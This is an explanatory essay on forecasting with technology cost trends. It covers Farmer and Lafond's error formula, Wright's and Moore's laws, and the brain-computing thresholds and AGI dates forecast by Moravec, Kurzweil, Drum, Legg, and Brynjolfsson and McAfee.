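The forecaster doesn't know μ and has to use an estimate, μ̂, taken from the last m yearly changes. Nobody can predict the shocks, so the forecast is y(t) + μ̂h. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves

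error = h(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next h shocks

If the shocks are independent, their variances add, and the sum has variance s²h. The estimate μ̂ is an average of m changes, each with variance s², so its own variance is s²/m. Multiplying an error by h multiplies its variance by h², which makes this part s²h²/m. Past shocks cause the error in μ̂ and future shocks cause the rest, so the two parts are independent and

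variance of the error = s² × (h + h²/m)

New shocks and the misestimated drift contribute equally to the variance of the forecast error when the forecast is as long as the record (h = m). In shorter forecasts, new shocks contribute more. The misestimated drift contributes more in longer forecasts, and it accounts for two-thirds of the variance when the forecast is twice as long as the record.

The estimate μ̂ also shows why the first year of the fitting window matters so much. When a forecaster averages the yearly changes, everything between the first and last values cancels:

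μ̂ = (y(t) − y(t−m)) / m

If the data start in an unusually expensive year, the trend looks too fast, and more data from the years in between does not correct this.

Two refinements make the errors larger. The forecaster has to estimate s as well, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated s, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). That doubles it for a record of five changes but adds only 12 percent for one of 20. The other refinement concerns shocks that are not independent. In many of the series a bad year tended to follow a bad year, partly because yearly figures are often averages over the year, and averaging spreads one shock over two figures. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the next year:

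y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

where v(t) is the new shock and θ is the share that carries over. The variance of the forecast error becomes

s²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (h + h²/m)]

This is the earlier formula when θ = 0. Raising θ to 0.63, the value they settled on, makes the error bars of a long forecast nearly 40 percent wider.

### From cost errors to dates

The transistor has a drift of −0.50 and a typical shock of 0.24. For a forecast 20 years ahead based on 20 yearly changes, h + h²/m is 20 + 400/20 = 40. If shocks are independent, the standard deviation of the logarithm of cost is 0.24 × √40 = 1.5. The formula for correlated shocks raises it to 2.1. About 95 percent of outcomes fall within two standard deviations of the forecast, which with correlated shocks includes costs up to 61 times higher or lower than forecast.

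The 95 percent band can be converted into a range of dates by choosing a threshold that the central forecast reaches in exactly 5, 20 or 40 years and finding when each edge of the band reaches it.

| Central forecast of the crossing | Error in cost, independent shocks | Error in cost, correlated shocks | Range of crossing dates, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.3-fold | 4.8-fold | 3 to 10 years |
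| 20 years | 21-fold | 61-fold | 14 to 32 years |
| 40 years | 190-fold | 1,300-fold | 29 to 60 years |

Even with a 61-fold error, the forecast still gives some useful information about the date, because the cost is expected to fall about 22,000-fold over the 20 years. The ranges extend further on the late side because the band keeps widening over time.

The forecast for solar panels is much less certain. With a drift of −0.10, a typical shock of 0.15 and the same 20-year record, the range for a crossing expected in 20 years runs from about 7 years to more than 300. Data this noisy barely show over 20 years that the price is falling at all. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes for solar, which narrowed the range considerably. They estimated a chance of about 5 percent that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

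### What the hindcasts found

The errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula predicts. But with independent shocks, the formula predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones, so Farmer and Lafond had to assume correlated shocks, with θ = 0.63, to match them. They chose that value because it fitted, so the agreement in overall size is partly built in. Still, that single value reproduced the errors at 20 different forecast horizons, which fitting θ did not guarantee.

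When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25, so the larger value of 0.63 may reflect other faults in the model, such as a drift that changes over time. They say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified, since most records have only 15 or 20 points. The width of the formula's error bars is therefore approximate for any new forecast.

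Farmer and Lafond repeated the hindcasts with fitting windows of 4 to 16 yearly changes. The forecast errors shrank as the window grew, roughly as expected if each technology's drift stays constant. This is a reason to keep older data even when the latest few years look faster or slower. The main comparison stopped at 16 because fewer than a third of the series were long enough to go further.

The forecasts showed no detectable bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, so the predicted dates were somewhat too early. Few data series are long enough to test this, and the bias might be specific to those series.

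Some trends in the data changed abruptly, which statisticians call structural breaks. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks, but their hindcasts included them, so the formula had to match the resulting errors too. They concluded that breaks were neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless. That conclusion is reasonable for the whole collection, but less reassuring for someone forecasting a single technology that is about to slow down. DRAM makers quadrupled the capacity of a chip every three years for two decades, then doubled it every two years from 1998, and doubled it only once between 2006 and 2010. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by Rieber and Luke Muehlhauser, describes this slowdown and another break with a different cause. Hard disks had become cheaper for about 30 years until floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October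 2011 and prices rose.

Slow changes in the doubling time are harder to detect with these data, because apart from milk, no record among the 53 technologies is longer than 40 years. Farmer and Lafond remark in a footnote that computing has improved super-exponentially over long periods, so Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of 50 years or less. They base this partly on the six long series that Nagy and colleagues tested in 2011, five of which begin in the nineteenth century.

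Farmer and Lafond don't report any comparison with S-curves, but *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites them as evidence that S-shaped stretches, like the waves in Intel's chip density, don't last and that the long-run trend is exponential. Farmer and Lafond's results fit that view, but they tested only the weaker claim that exponential trends forecast tolerably well.

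Even if trend forecasts are only tolerable, they may still be better than the alternatives. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports a 2021 comparison in which projections from past data predicted the costs of energy technologies better than expert judgement did. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) applied this family of methods to the whole energy system in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. They point out that most energy models had overestimated the cost of renewables.

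### Time or production

A doubling time treats progress as something that happens with the calendar. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different rule after studying the cost of aircraft: cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. Wright's law can be written as

y = y0 + ωx

where y is again the logarithm of cost, x is the logarithm of cumulative production, and ω is negative. One explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things. If so, a government or company could bring costs down sooner by buying more, whereas under Moore's law it could only wait.

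Nagy and colleagues compared six such rules in hindcasts on 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that attributes progress to economies of scale, and is based on yearly production, did worse over short periods. Another rule, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers removed it from the comparison.

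Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r and cost changes exponentially at rate μ, then Wright's law holds automatically, with ω = μ/r. Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case, which explains the near-tie. For solar panels, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports a μ of −0.121 and an r of 0.318, which implies an ω of −0.38, the same as the value measured directly. The price fell by about 23 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. In the paper's 41-year solar record, the price halved every 5.7 years. In the 34-year record that Farmer and Lafond had used, it halved every 6.9 years.

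Lafond and colleagues then compared Moore's law with Wright's law on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it the large advantage of knowing production in the years being forecast. Cumulative production, which Wright's law uses to predict costs, rises so steadily that it carries almost the same information as the date. Adding up production over the years smooths out its fluctuations. When production grows by about 10 percent a year, the yearly growth of cumulative production varies less than a quarter as much as the growth of production.

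To separate the two laws, researchers need a period when production changed for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used the Second World War, when military demand drove American output up and down. They found that progress over time and production experience mattered in roughly similar proportions.

A forecaster who extends a price trend therefore also assumes, at least in part, that production will keep growing at its past rate. If the growth rate of cumulative solar production halved, a pure version of Wright's law would predict that the price takes over 11 years to halve instead of 5.7, while Moore's law would still predict 5.7 years.

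Forecasts based on Wright's law also depend on the choice of window, because they require a forecast of production. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of space launches, projects that the cost will fall from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $300 in 2040. This assumes that the payload sent into orbit keeps growing at its average rate since 2010, when the study finds that learning sped up. The study's slower and faster scenarios use average growth over 30 and 10 years, respectively.

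### Limits of the test

The records give the cost, or sometimes the price, of a unit that may have changed over time. A modern television does far more than an early one, and a transistor in a current chip is faster than one sold separately in the 1960s. Farmer and Lafond expect better data to reduce the forecast errors, which is plausible if the mismatched units mainly add noise.

Selection is a more serious problem, and it probably makes trends look more reliable than they are. Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of data on cost and production, which excluded products that failed after three years or never sold. Lafond and colleagues took their series from published studies of falling costs, and they warn of a strong sample bias.

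Farmer and Lafond added some hindsight to a test designed to avoid it when they removed the 13 technologies that had not improved. They applied the filter to each complete record, including the years they later forecast. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known that nuclear power would end up among the 13. Their results therefore describe technologies whose costs fell over the whole record, and the chance that a promising trend reverses is higher than the formula implies. They repeated the test on random halves of the 53 technologies and got similar results, but that check can't measure the effect of excluding the 13.

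The choice of measure can produce regularity too. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports a smooth trend in infantry weapons over 800 years, from longbows to assault rifles. Projectile energy followed no simple trend, so Kott, Perconti and Leslie searched for a weighted combination of range, rate of fire, projectile mass and velocity that did. Such a trend may help in planning research, but its smoothness is weak evidence that anything important will continue.

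The hindcasts test only whether a cost reaches the forecast level on time. They include no thresholds for new abilities, so they cannot show whether a machine would gain an ability once computing became cheap enough. The error formula also assumes that the threshold is known exactly, and a longer cost record would not reduce uncertainty about it.

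## Dates for computers to match the human brain

To predict when a machine will be as capable as a person, a forecaster needs to know how much computing such a machine requires. One way to estimate this is to estimate how much computing the human brain does, since it is the only known example of general intelligence. A price trend then gives the year when that much computing becomes affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the journalist Kevin Drum all used this method and arrived at dates in the 2020s, although their brain estimates differed by a factor of up to 200.

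### Moravec and the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because he could compare it with robot vision programs. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

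100 instructions × 1,000,000 points × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The estimate for the retina is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second, then a common measure of computer speed). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives an estimate of 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain.

The weakest step is scaling from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec had no programs that did the work of the rest of the brain, so he assumed that equal volumes of nerve tissue do equal amounts of computing. Scaling by the number of neurons gives a much lower estimate. He put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would make the brain equivalent to 10^12 instructions per second. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that he scaled by neuron count in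 the 1980s and got 10^13, then changed to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the chess computer that narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would need about 3 million MIPS to match that speed, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But Moravec had no separate estimate of that fraction, and a brain estimate ten times larger would fit equally well if Kasparov used a three-hundredth.

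The threshold also included a price. Moravec expected supercomputers to match the brain within a decade, but saw no reason to use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. By his account, the computing power that $1,000 could buy had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s.

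He predicted that the hardware would arrive in the 2020s "at the present rate". In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS, so reaching 100 million MIPS required 26.6 doublings. That would take until about 2017 if each doubling took 12 months, 2030 if it took 18 and 2043 if it took 24. His forecast therefore allowed for slower growth than the yearly doubling he saw at the time.

Moravec's earlier dates depended on how much he expected people to spend. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. By the late 1970s he expected a single supercomputer to have enough in about 20 years. In the 1980s he predicted 10^13 operations per second in a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s he predicted 10^14 in a $1,000 machine by about 2030. The later target required a hundred times more computing per dollar, which should have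 added ten years at an 18-month doubling time. The date hardly moved because price-performance had improved faster than he expected in the meantime.

Moravec argued that more powerful hardware should make AI more capable. He wrote that AI programs ran on about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because researchers used the gains in hardware to get cheaper and more numerous machines. The power available to each program then doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and long-stalled work on reading text and driving began to succeed. Even so, he didn't expect full human ability as soon as the hardware was ready. In his 1999 *Scientific American* article, "Rise of the Robots", he predicted that machines would start to rival human intelligence in 2050.

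### Kurzweil's curve since 1900

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He had used the same figure in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he lowered it to 10^16 for a machine that reproduces what each brain region does. He estimated that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10^19.

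| Estimate | Calculations per second | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | 10^12 | Switching operations in the brain |
| Moravec, 1980s | 10^13 | Retina, scaled by neuron count |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Retina, scaled by volume |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | Function of each brain region |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | Connections multiplied by their speed |
| Kurzweil, 2005, detailed simulation | 10^19 | Behaviour of every neuron and connection |

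Kurzweil's price trend covered far more history than Moore's law. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, after inflation, for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The earliest were the electromechanical calculators used in the US census, followed by machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these five technologies. Kurzweil argued that each technology follows an S-curve, but that a new one takes over when the old one nears its limit, so overall growth continues.

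Kurzweil's points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moravec had found a similar curve, but this only weakly confirms Kurzweil's result, because *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, the source list for Kurzweil's chart, includes Moravec's data.

Kurzweil explained the bend with a small model. Let V be the power of a computer of fixed cost, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount spent on them:

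V = c1 × W

dW/dt = c2 × N × V

If spending on computers is constant, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its size, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil assumed that spending also grows exponentially, so the growth rate of knowledge rises exponentially too. He called this double exponential growth. The model shows how acceleration could happen, but it assumes that spending keeps growing at a steady rate and that each unit of computing keeps adding as much knowledge as before, and the chart does not test either assumption.

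For the forecast, Kurzweil used a formula fitted to the data:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is calculations per second per $1,000. The doubling time in this formula shrinks from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950, 14.5 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. S reaches 2 × 10^16 late in 2023, which is the date Kurzweil listed. Elsewhere in the same essay he wrote that personal computers would match the brain by around 2020, but for that year the formula gives only about a seventeenth of the computing required.

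Fitting the trend to a long period shows that the growth rate has risen, but this makes the date earlier only if the forecaster assumes that the rate will keep rising. The next table starts from the formula's value for 2000 and applies three rules for later growth.

| Growth after 2000 | Doubling time | $1,000 buys 2 × 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of 1900–2000 | 25 months | 2048 |
| Rate reached in 2000 | 14.5 months | 2028 |
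| Kurzweil's formula | 14.5 months, shrinking to 11 | 2023 |

Fitting a straight line to the same century of data would have given a date about 24 years later than Kurzweil's.

Extending the bend also makes the forecast depend on very old machines. If the machines of 1900 delivered ten times as much computing power per dollar as the formula implies, a curve of the same type through that point and the formula's values for 1950 and 2000 bends more sharply and reaches the threshold in 2021. If they delivered a tenth as much, the date is 2026. Errors of this size are quite possible. Between 1900 and 1940, Kurzweil's three-year doubling implies about a 10,000-fold improvement, while Moravec reported a thousandfold one. The seven-year doubling that Jim Gray found for 1890 to 1960 implies only about a fiftyfold improvement.

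Kurzweil also changed the unit of calculation in his projection. From 2000 onwards, he assumed that machines would do the simple calculations used in neural networks, which he considered at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimated that this made his date about six years earlier, so with ordinary calculations it would have been about 2029.

### Tuomi's objections and Kurzweil's reply

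In 2002 Tuomi used the shifting definitions of Moore's law to argue that it had never accurately described the development of chips and that people had chosen the supporting data after the fact. His criticism of Moore's law is sound. Kurzweil replied in 2003, relying on his 2001 argument that the trend that matters is computing per dollar, to which transistor counts are only one contributor. This is a good answer because he had named a single quantity, and a forecast of brain-scale computing needs no particular number of transistors. However, his switch to cheaper neural-network calculations is an example of the flexibility Tuomi criticised.

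Tuomi also objected that Moore, in his 1975 talk, plotted the newest chip at about 32,000 components and then calculated as though it had 64,000, although it stored only 16,384 bits. The objection is fair but changes little. Using 16,000 components gives 14 doublings since 1959 instead of 16, and a doubling time of 13.7 months instead of 12. The objection doesn't affect Kurzweil's chart, which measures something else.

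The disagreement over the doubling time matters much more. The economist Arnold Kling, discussing Tuomi's article, noted that the data tend to show a doubling time perhaps closer to three years than to 18 months, and that the difference is very significant for predictions as long-range as Kurzweil's. Kling gave no date, but one can be calculated. Kurzweil needed 22.9 more doublings from the formula's level in 2000, which would take until about 2069 at three years each.

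Part of the gap arises because Tuomi and Kurzweil measured different things. Tuomi used quality-adjusted price studies, which are meant to track how much more useful computers have become to their buyers, while Kurzweil counted calculations. Kurzweil's measure is appropriate if the threshold is a number of calculations per second. Tuomi's is better for judging economic effects, since users may get little from extra calculations.

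They also disagreed about causes. Tuomi thought chips had improved quickly because manufacturers could sell almost anything they learned to make, an unusual economic situation that he expected to change. Kurzweil considered acceleration a property of every evolutionary process and called the resources for it "relatively unbounded". Tuomi has the better case, because Kurzweil's own model produces acceleration only if spending on computers keeps growing exponentially, and that depends on customers and investors.

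### Drum and Lake Michigan

Kevin Drum's version, published in *Mother Jones* in 2013, reached many readers who had never seen Kurzweil's charts. Drum imagined filling an empty Lake Michigan, starting with one fluid ounce of water in 1940 and doubling the amount every 18 months. ConservativeHome recounts that after 70 years the lake has only a few inches of water here and there, but by 2025 it is full. Wood (2013), in *Your Brain = Lake Michigan*, reports that the lake's volume in fluid ounces stood for the brain's computing power, 10 petaflops or 10^16 calculations per second, which Drum expected an average computer to have by 2025.

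Drum used the Lake Michigan illustration to explain why progress in AI looked so unimpressive. In Mother Jones' *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?*, he described it as his version of Kurzweil's chessboard analogy and argued that driverless cars and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, were just what one would expect to see shortly before true AI. The illustration shows that progress can look slow even when the goal is close, but it can't establish that the goal is close, because the size of the computing task, unlike that of the lake, is unknown.

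The date depends heavily on the doubling time of 18 months. At that rate, about 57 doublings fit between 1940 and 2025 (85 ÷ 1.5 = 56.7). The same number of doublings would have taken until about 1997 at 12 months each, and would take until about 2053 at 24 months each.

The brain figure doesn't match the schedule either. A rise from 1 to 10^16 takes only 53 doublings, which end in about 2020.

| Doubling time | 10^16, from 1940 | Drum's 57 doublings, from 1940 |
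|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1993 | 1997 |
| 18 months | 2020 | 2025 |
| 24 months | 2046 | 2053 |

The discrepancy arises because Lake Michigan holds about 4,900 cubic kilometres of water, or 1.7 × 10^17 US fluid ounces, which is 17 times the brain figure of 10^16. Filling the lake takes 57 doublings, so 2025 is the correct date for the lake but about five years too late for the brain figure.

Another passage in Drum's article implies a later date. The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013) quotes him as writing that computers had gone from a trillionth of the brain's power to a thousandth. That is a billionfold rise, or 30 doublings, in the 73 years from 1940, so each doubling took about 29 months. At that rate, the remaining thousandfold rise would take until about 2037. The date is rough because the figures are round, but the growth Drum described was much slower than the rate he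 used in his lake example.

Some readers later treated the illustration as a measurement. In *Prashant Kotak's Shortform*, Kotak wrote after the end of 2025 that the lake had filled up and that the water would reach twice the lake's volume in another 18 months. The illustration showed only a projection, so it can't establish whether computers kept up with that schedule.

### What a hundredfold disagreement costs

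Moravec and Kurzweil estimate the brain's computing power at 10^14 and 10^16 operations per second, a difference of a factor of 100, or 6.6 doublings. That difference moves the date when computers match the brain by only about 7 years if computing power doubles every 12 months, but by about 10 years at 18 months and 13 years at 24.

During the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that if he was off by a factor of a thousand, computers would match the brain only nine years later than he forecast, and if he was off by a factor of a billion, only 26 years later. Those figures imply a doubling time of less than 11 months. With a doubling time of 18 months, the delays would be 15 and 45 years, and with 24 months, they would be 20 and 60 years. Kurzweil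 could dismiss uncertainty about the brain only because he was confident that the doubling time was short.

Later research has not settled how much computing power is needed to match the human brain. In a 2020 review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He put the chance that it would take more than 10^21, a million times as many, at up to 10 percent.

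### The hardware of 2025

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for personal computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. It performs about 105 trillion calculations per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers, or roughly 5 × 10^13 per $1,000. Nvidia also advertises about 3,350 trillion operations per second for AI work, or 1.7 × 10^15 per $1,000, but that figure is for less precise 4-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip half the multiplications. A fair comparison has to give both figures because the brain estimates don't specify how precise a calculation has to be.

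| Forecast | Threshold per $1,000 | Predicted date | Share of threshold reached in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 2020s | 0.5 to 17 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | About 2023 | 0.005 to 0.17 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | 2020 or 2023 | 0.003 to 0.08 |

By this measure, Moravec's hardware forecast was accurate and Kurzweil's was too early. At the 1.7-year doubling time that Epoch AI reports for AI chip performance per dollar, $1,000 would buy 10^16 operations per second between about 2029 and 2038. These comparisons make the forecasts look a little better than they should, because they leave out the cost of the rest of the computer. The average computer, which Drum's forecast was about, was further behind. Microsoft's standard for an AI laptop requires a processor that performs 40 trillion low-precision operations per second, 1/250 of 10^16.

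Measured from the formula's level in 2000, computing per dollar doubled every 16 to 21 months up to 2025. This was much faster than the three-year doubling in Kling's comment, but slower than the 14.5 months Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000, and he had expected growth to accelerate further. Kurzweil had attributed the fast growth of his time to chips whose transistor counts and speed both doubled every 24 months, a combined fourfold gain equivalent to one doubling a year. Clock speeds stopped rising a few years later. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), an updated version of his chart, calls the long trend a pure exponential.

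Supercomputers came closer to their predicted dates. The fastest one passed Moravec's 10^14 in 2005, three years before the end of the ten years he had allowed. Kurzweil expected 2 × 10^16 by 2010, and the fastest machine passed that level on the standard benchmark in 2013. Neither event produced anything like human intelligence. This doesn't refute either man, since both had warned that hardware alone would not be enough, but it shows that the date when hardware reaches the brain's estimated computing power is a poor predictor of when human-level intelligence arrives.

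### A right date and its cause

The case for the forecasts is fairly strong. According to Moravec, many AI researchers in the 1990s thought human-level machines were centuries away. By 2026, AI systems could solve difficult mathematical problems, write sophisticated software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Tom's Guide reports in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with all human cognitive abilities, in 2028 or 2029. He still sees weaknesses in memory, consistent reasoning and learning from new experience. If he is right, Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level machines by 2029 will have been accurate, and much better than a forecast that ignored the growth of computing would have been.

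The explanation behind the forecasts has proved less accurate. Moravec expected AI to arrive only once machines were cheap, because no one would devote an expensive one to imitating a person. Developers instead spent billions of dollars on hardware for training. By 2024, the company xAI was training models on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which together can perform about 10^20 low-precision operations per second. That is ten thousand times Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for one brain and a million times Moravec's. These brain estimates are for the computing needed to run a mind, which may be very different from the amount needed to create one. For this reason, Ajeya Cotra based the thresholds in her 2020 forecast on training.

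Moravec foresaw part of this arrangement. He described large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, that would learn from big collections of examples and pass the results on to many smaller machines. Kurzweil instead thought the most promising source of software was a detailed scan of the brain, eventually made by microscopic robots in its blood vessels. Developers made very little use of brain scans in building language models, which they trained on text.

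Abilities also arrived in a different order than forecast. Moravec compared growing computer power to a flood that would cover arithmetic first, then chess and theorem proving, and finally locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. Machines did master chess early, but they could converse fluently on almost any subject well before robots could do ordinary housework, so social interaction came long before the other two abilities he placed last. The amount of text available for training explains this better than the amount of brain tissue each ability uses.

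The arrival of human-level AI in the 2020s would also be weak evidence for any particular brain estimate. At an 18-month doubling time, a tenfold error in the threshold shifts the forecast date by only five years. Arrival in 2028 would be compatible with an estimate of 10^14, with one of 10^16, and with the brain estimate being irrelevant. The fast growth of computing made many things possible in the same two decades, so a forecaster could pick the right period without knowing which of them would matter.

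Kurzweil's general record does not settle the question either. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) credits him with predicting in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. In 2010 he rated his own predictions as 86 percent accurate, but some independent estimates were much lower.

### Legg's forecast for 2028

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, adopted the computing trend from this tradition but put much less weight on the brain threshold. He has traced his forecast to reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around the turn of the century, and for the next ten years he predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) replaced the single date with a distribution. The most likely year was still 2025, the average was 2028, and he gave a 90 percent chance that the date would fall between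 2018 and 2036.

Legg began with a graph of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years and projected 10^18 calculations per second by 2020. The first machine to sustain that speed on the standard benchmark came in 2022. He had become more open to Kurzweil's claim of double exponential growth but doubted that it would last much longer. He concluded that a lack of computing power would probably not hold AGI back. He thought the main problem was finding the right algorithms, and that more computing power would help researchers search for them and let them use less efficient ones.

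Legg based the rest of his case on research in neuroscience and machine learning. Neuroscientists had found that the brain learns from rewards in ways that resemble known algorithms, and Legg guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something able to do the work of the cortex. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* describes the forecast as based on progress in neuroscience and AI. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that a 90 percent range of only 18 years needed an explanation of why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg answered that few people followed all the relevant fields and that those he had asked gave similar estimates, though he admitted that his sample was probably biased.

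In 2011 Legg added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. No single system combined all of these by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, which appeared in 2022, used one neural network to handle images, text and the control of a robot arm, but it still lacked hearing. The intermediate step came later than Legg expected, but he did not move the final date.

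Legg now defines the target by what a machine can do. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he proposed testing a system on a wide range of cognitive tasks and then searching for any on which it does worse than humans. If people try hard and find none, he would call it AGI. The definition he gave there does not include a brain-equivalent computing speed. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that in December 2025 he gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

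In September 2026 he was still comfortable with that estimate and thought it premature to declare that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In the December interview he predicted that full AGI, which would include achievements such as new scientific theories, would come three to six years after minimal AGI. The choice between those two definitions changes his date by at least as much as any revision he has made to the forecast since 1999.

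## Counting 32 doublings from 1958

In 2011 two MIT researchers, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, dated a turning point in business computing to 2006 by counting 32 doublings from 1958. They did this without estimating a target level of computing power, whereas Moravec, Kurzweil and Drum each had to estimate the brain's computing power before they could name a year. The number 32 comes from an old story about a chessboard.

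### The emperor's debt

The earliest known written version of the chessboard story dates from 1256. In the usual telling, a ruler is so pleased with the new game of chess that he lets its inventor choose a reward. The inventor asks for one grain of wheat or rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on up to the 64th. The ruler thinks the request is modest and agrees. Square n holds 2^(n−1) grains, and the first n squares together hold 2^n − 1.

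| Squares filled | Total grains | Weight as wheat, at 65 milligrams a grain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 17 grams |
| 16 | 65,535 | 4.3 kilograms |
| 32 | 2^32 − 1, or about 4.3 billion | 279 tonnes |
| 48 | About 2.8 × 10^14 | 18 million tonnes |
| 64 | 2^64 − 1, or about 1.8 × 10^19 | 1.2 trillion tonnes |

Filling the whole chessboard would take more than 1,400 times the world's current annual wheat harvest. In some versions of the story, the ruler beheads the inventor when he learns this.

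Kurzweil drew attention to the middle of the chessboard. He pointed out that after 32 squares the emperor owes about one large field's worth of rice, which he can still supply, and that the trouble comes in the second half. In *Turing's Prophecy*, a talk he had first given in 1995, Kurzweil (2001) counted about 32 doublings of computer performance since the relay machines of the early 1940s, so computing had just finished the first half of the board. He placed the 1950s on the sixth to eleventh squares and the early 1980s on the 25th.

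This schedule doesn't fit the 18-month doubling time that Kurzweil gave in the same talk. Konrad Zuse's relay computer, the Z3, first ran in 1941, and fitting 32 doublings between then and 1995 means about 20 months for each. With 18-month doublings, computing would have reached the middle of the board in 1989.

The halfway point also moved over time. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (2000), Kurzweil again counted about 32 doublings and placed the halfway point at the end of the 1990s. Sinosplice's *The Singularity and the Chinese History of Chess* (2010) quotes a later version that has "slightly more than 32 doublings". In 2015 Business Insider's *Google's genius futurist uses this zany Asian folktale to explain how technology* still reported that Kurzweil placed us in the middle of the board, although 20 years at 18 months per doubling should have moved computing 13 squares further on.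 The article relied on an essay from 2001, so the mistake may not be Kurzweil's.

### From 1958 to 2006

Brynjolfsson and McAfee turned Kurzweil's rough remark into a calculation in their 2011 e-book *Race Against the Machine*. The blog post *Moore's Law and the second half of the chessboard* (2015) reproduces the passage. They started from 1958 because in that year the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, added information technology as a category of business investment. For the doubling time they used the popular 18 months, a figure that Moore traced to a colleague's claim about performance. A slide by McAfee, in *The Second Machine Age*, a lecture named after the pair's next book, shows the whole sum:

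1958 + 32 × 1.5 = 2006

This is the usual date formula with the number of doublings fixed at 32, so it doesn't need a threshold. Brynjolfsson and McAfee didn't have to decide how much computing power businesses had in 1958, or how much they would need for anything to change.

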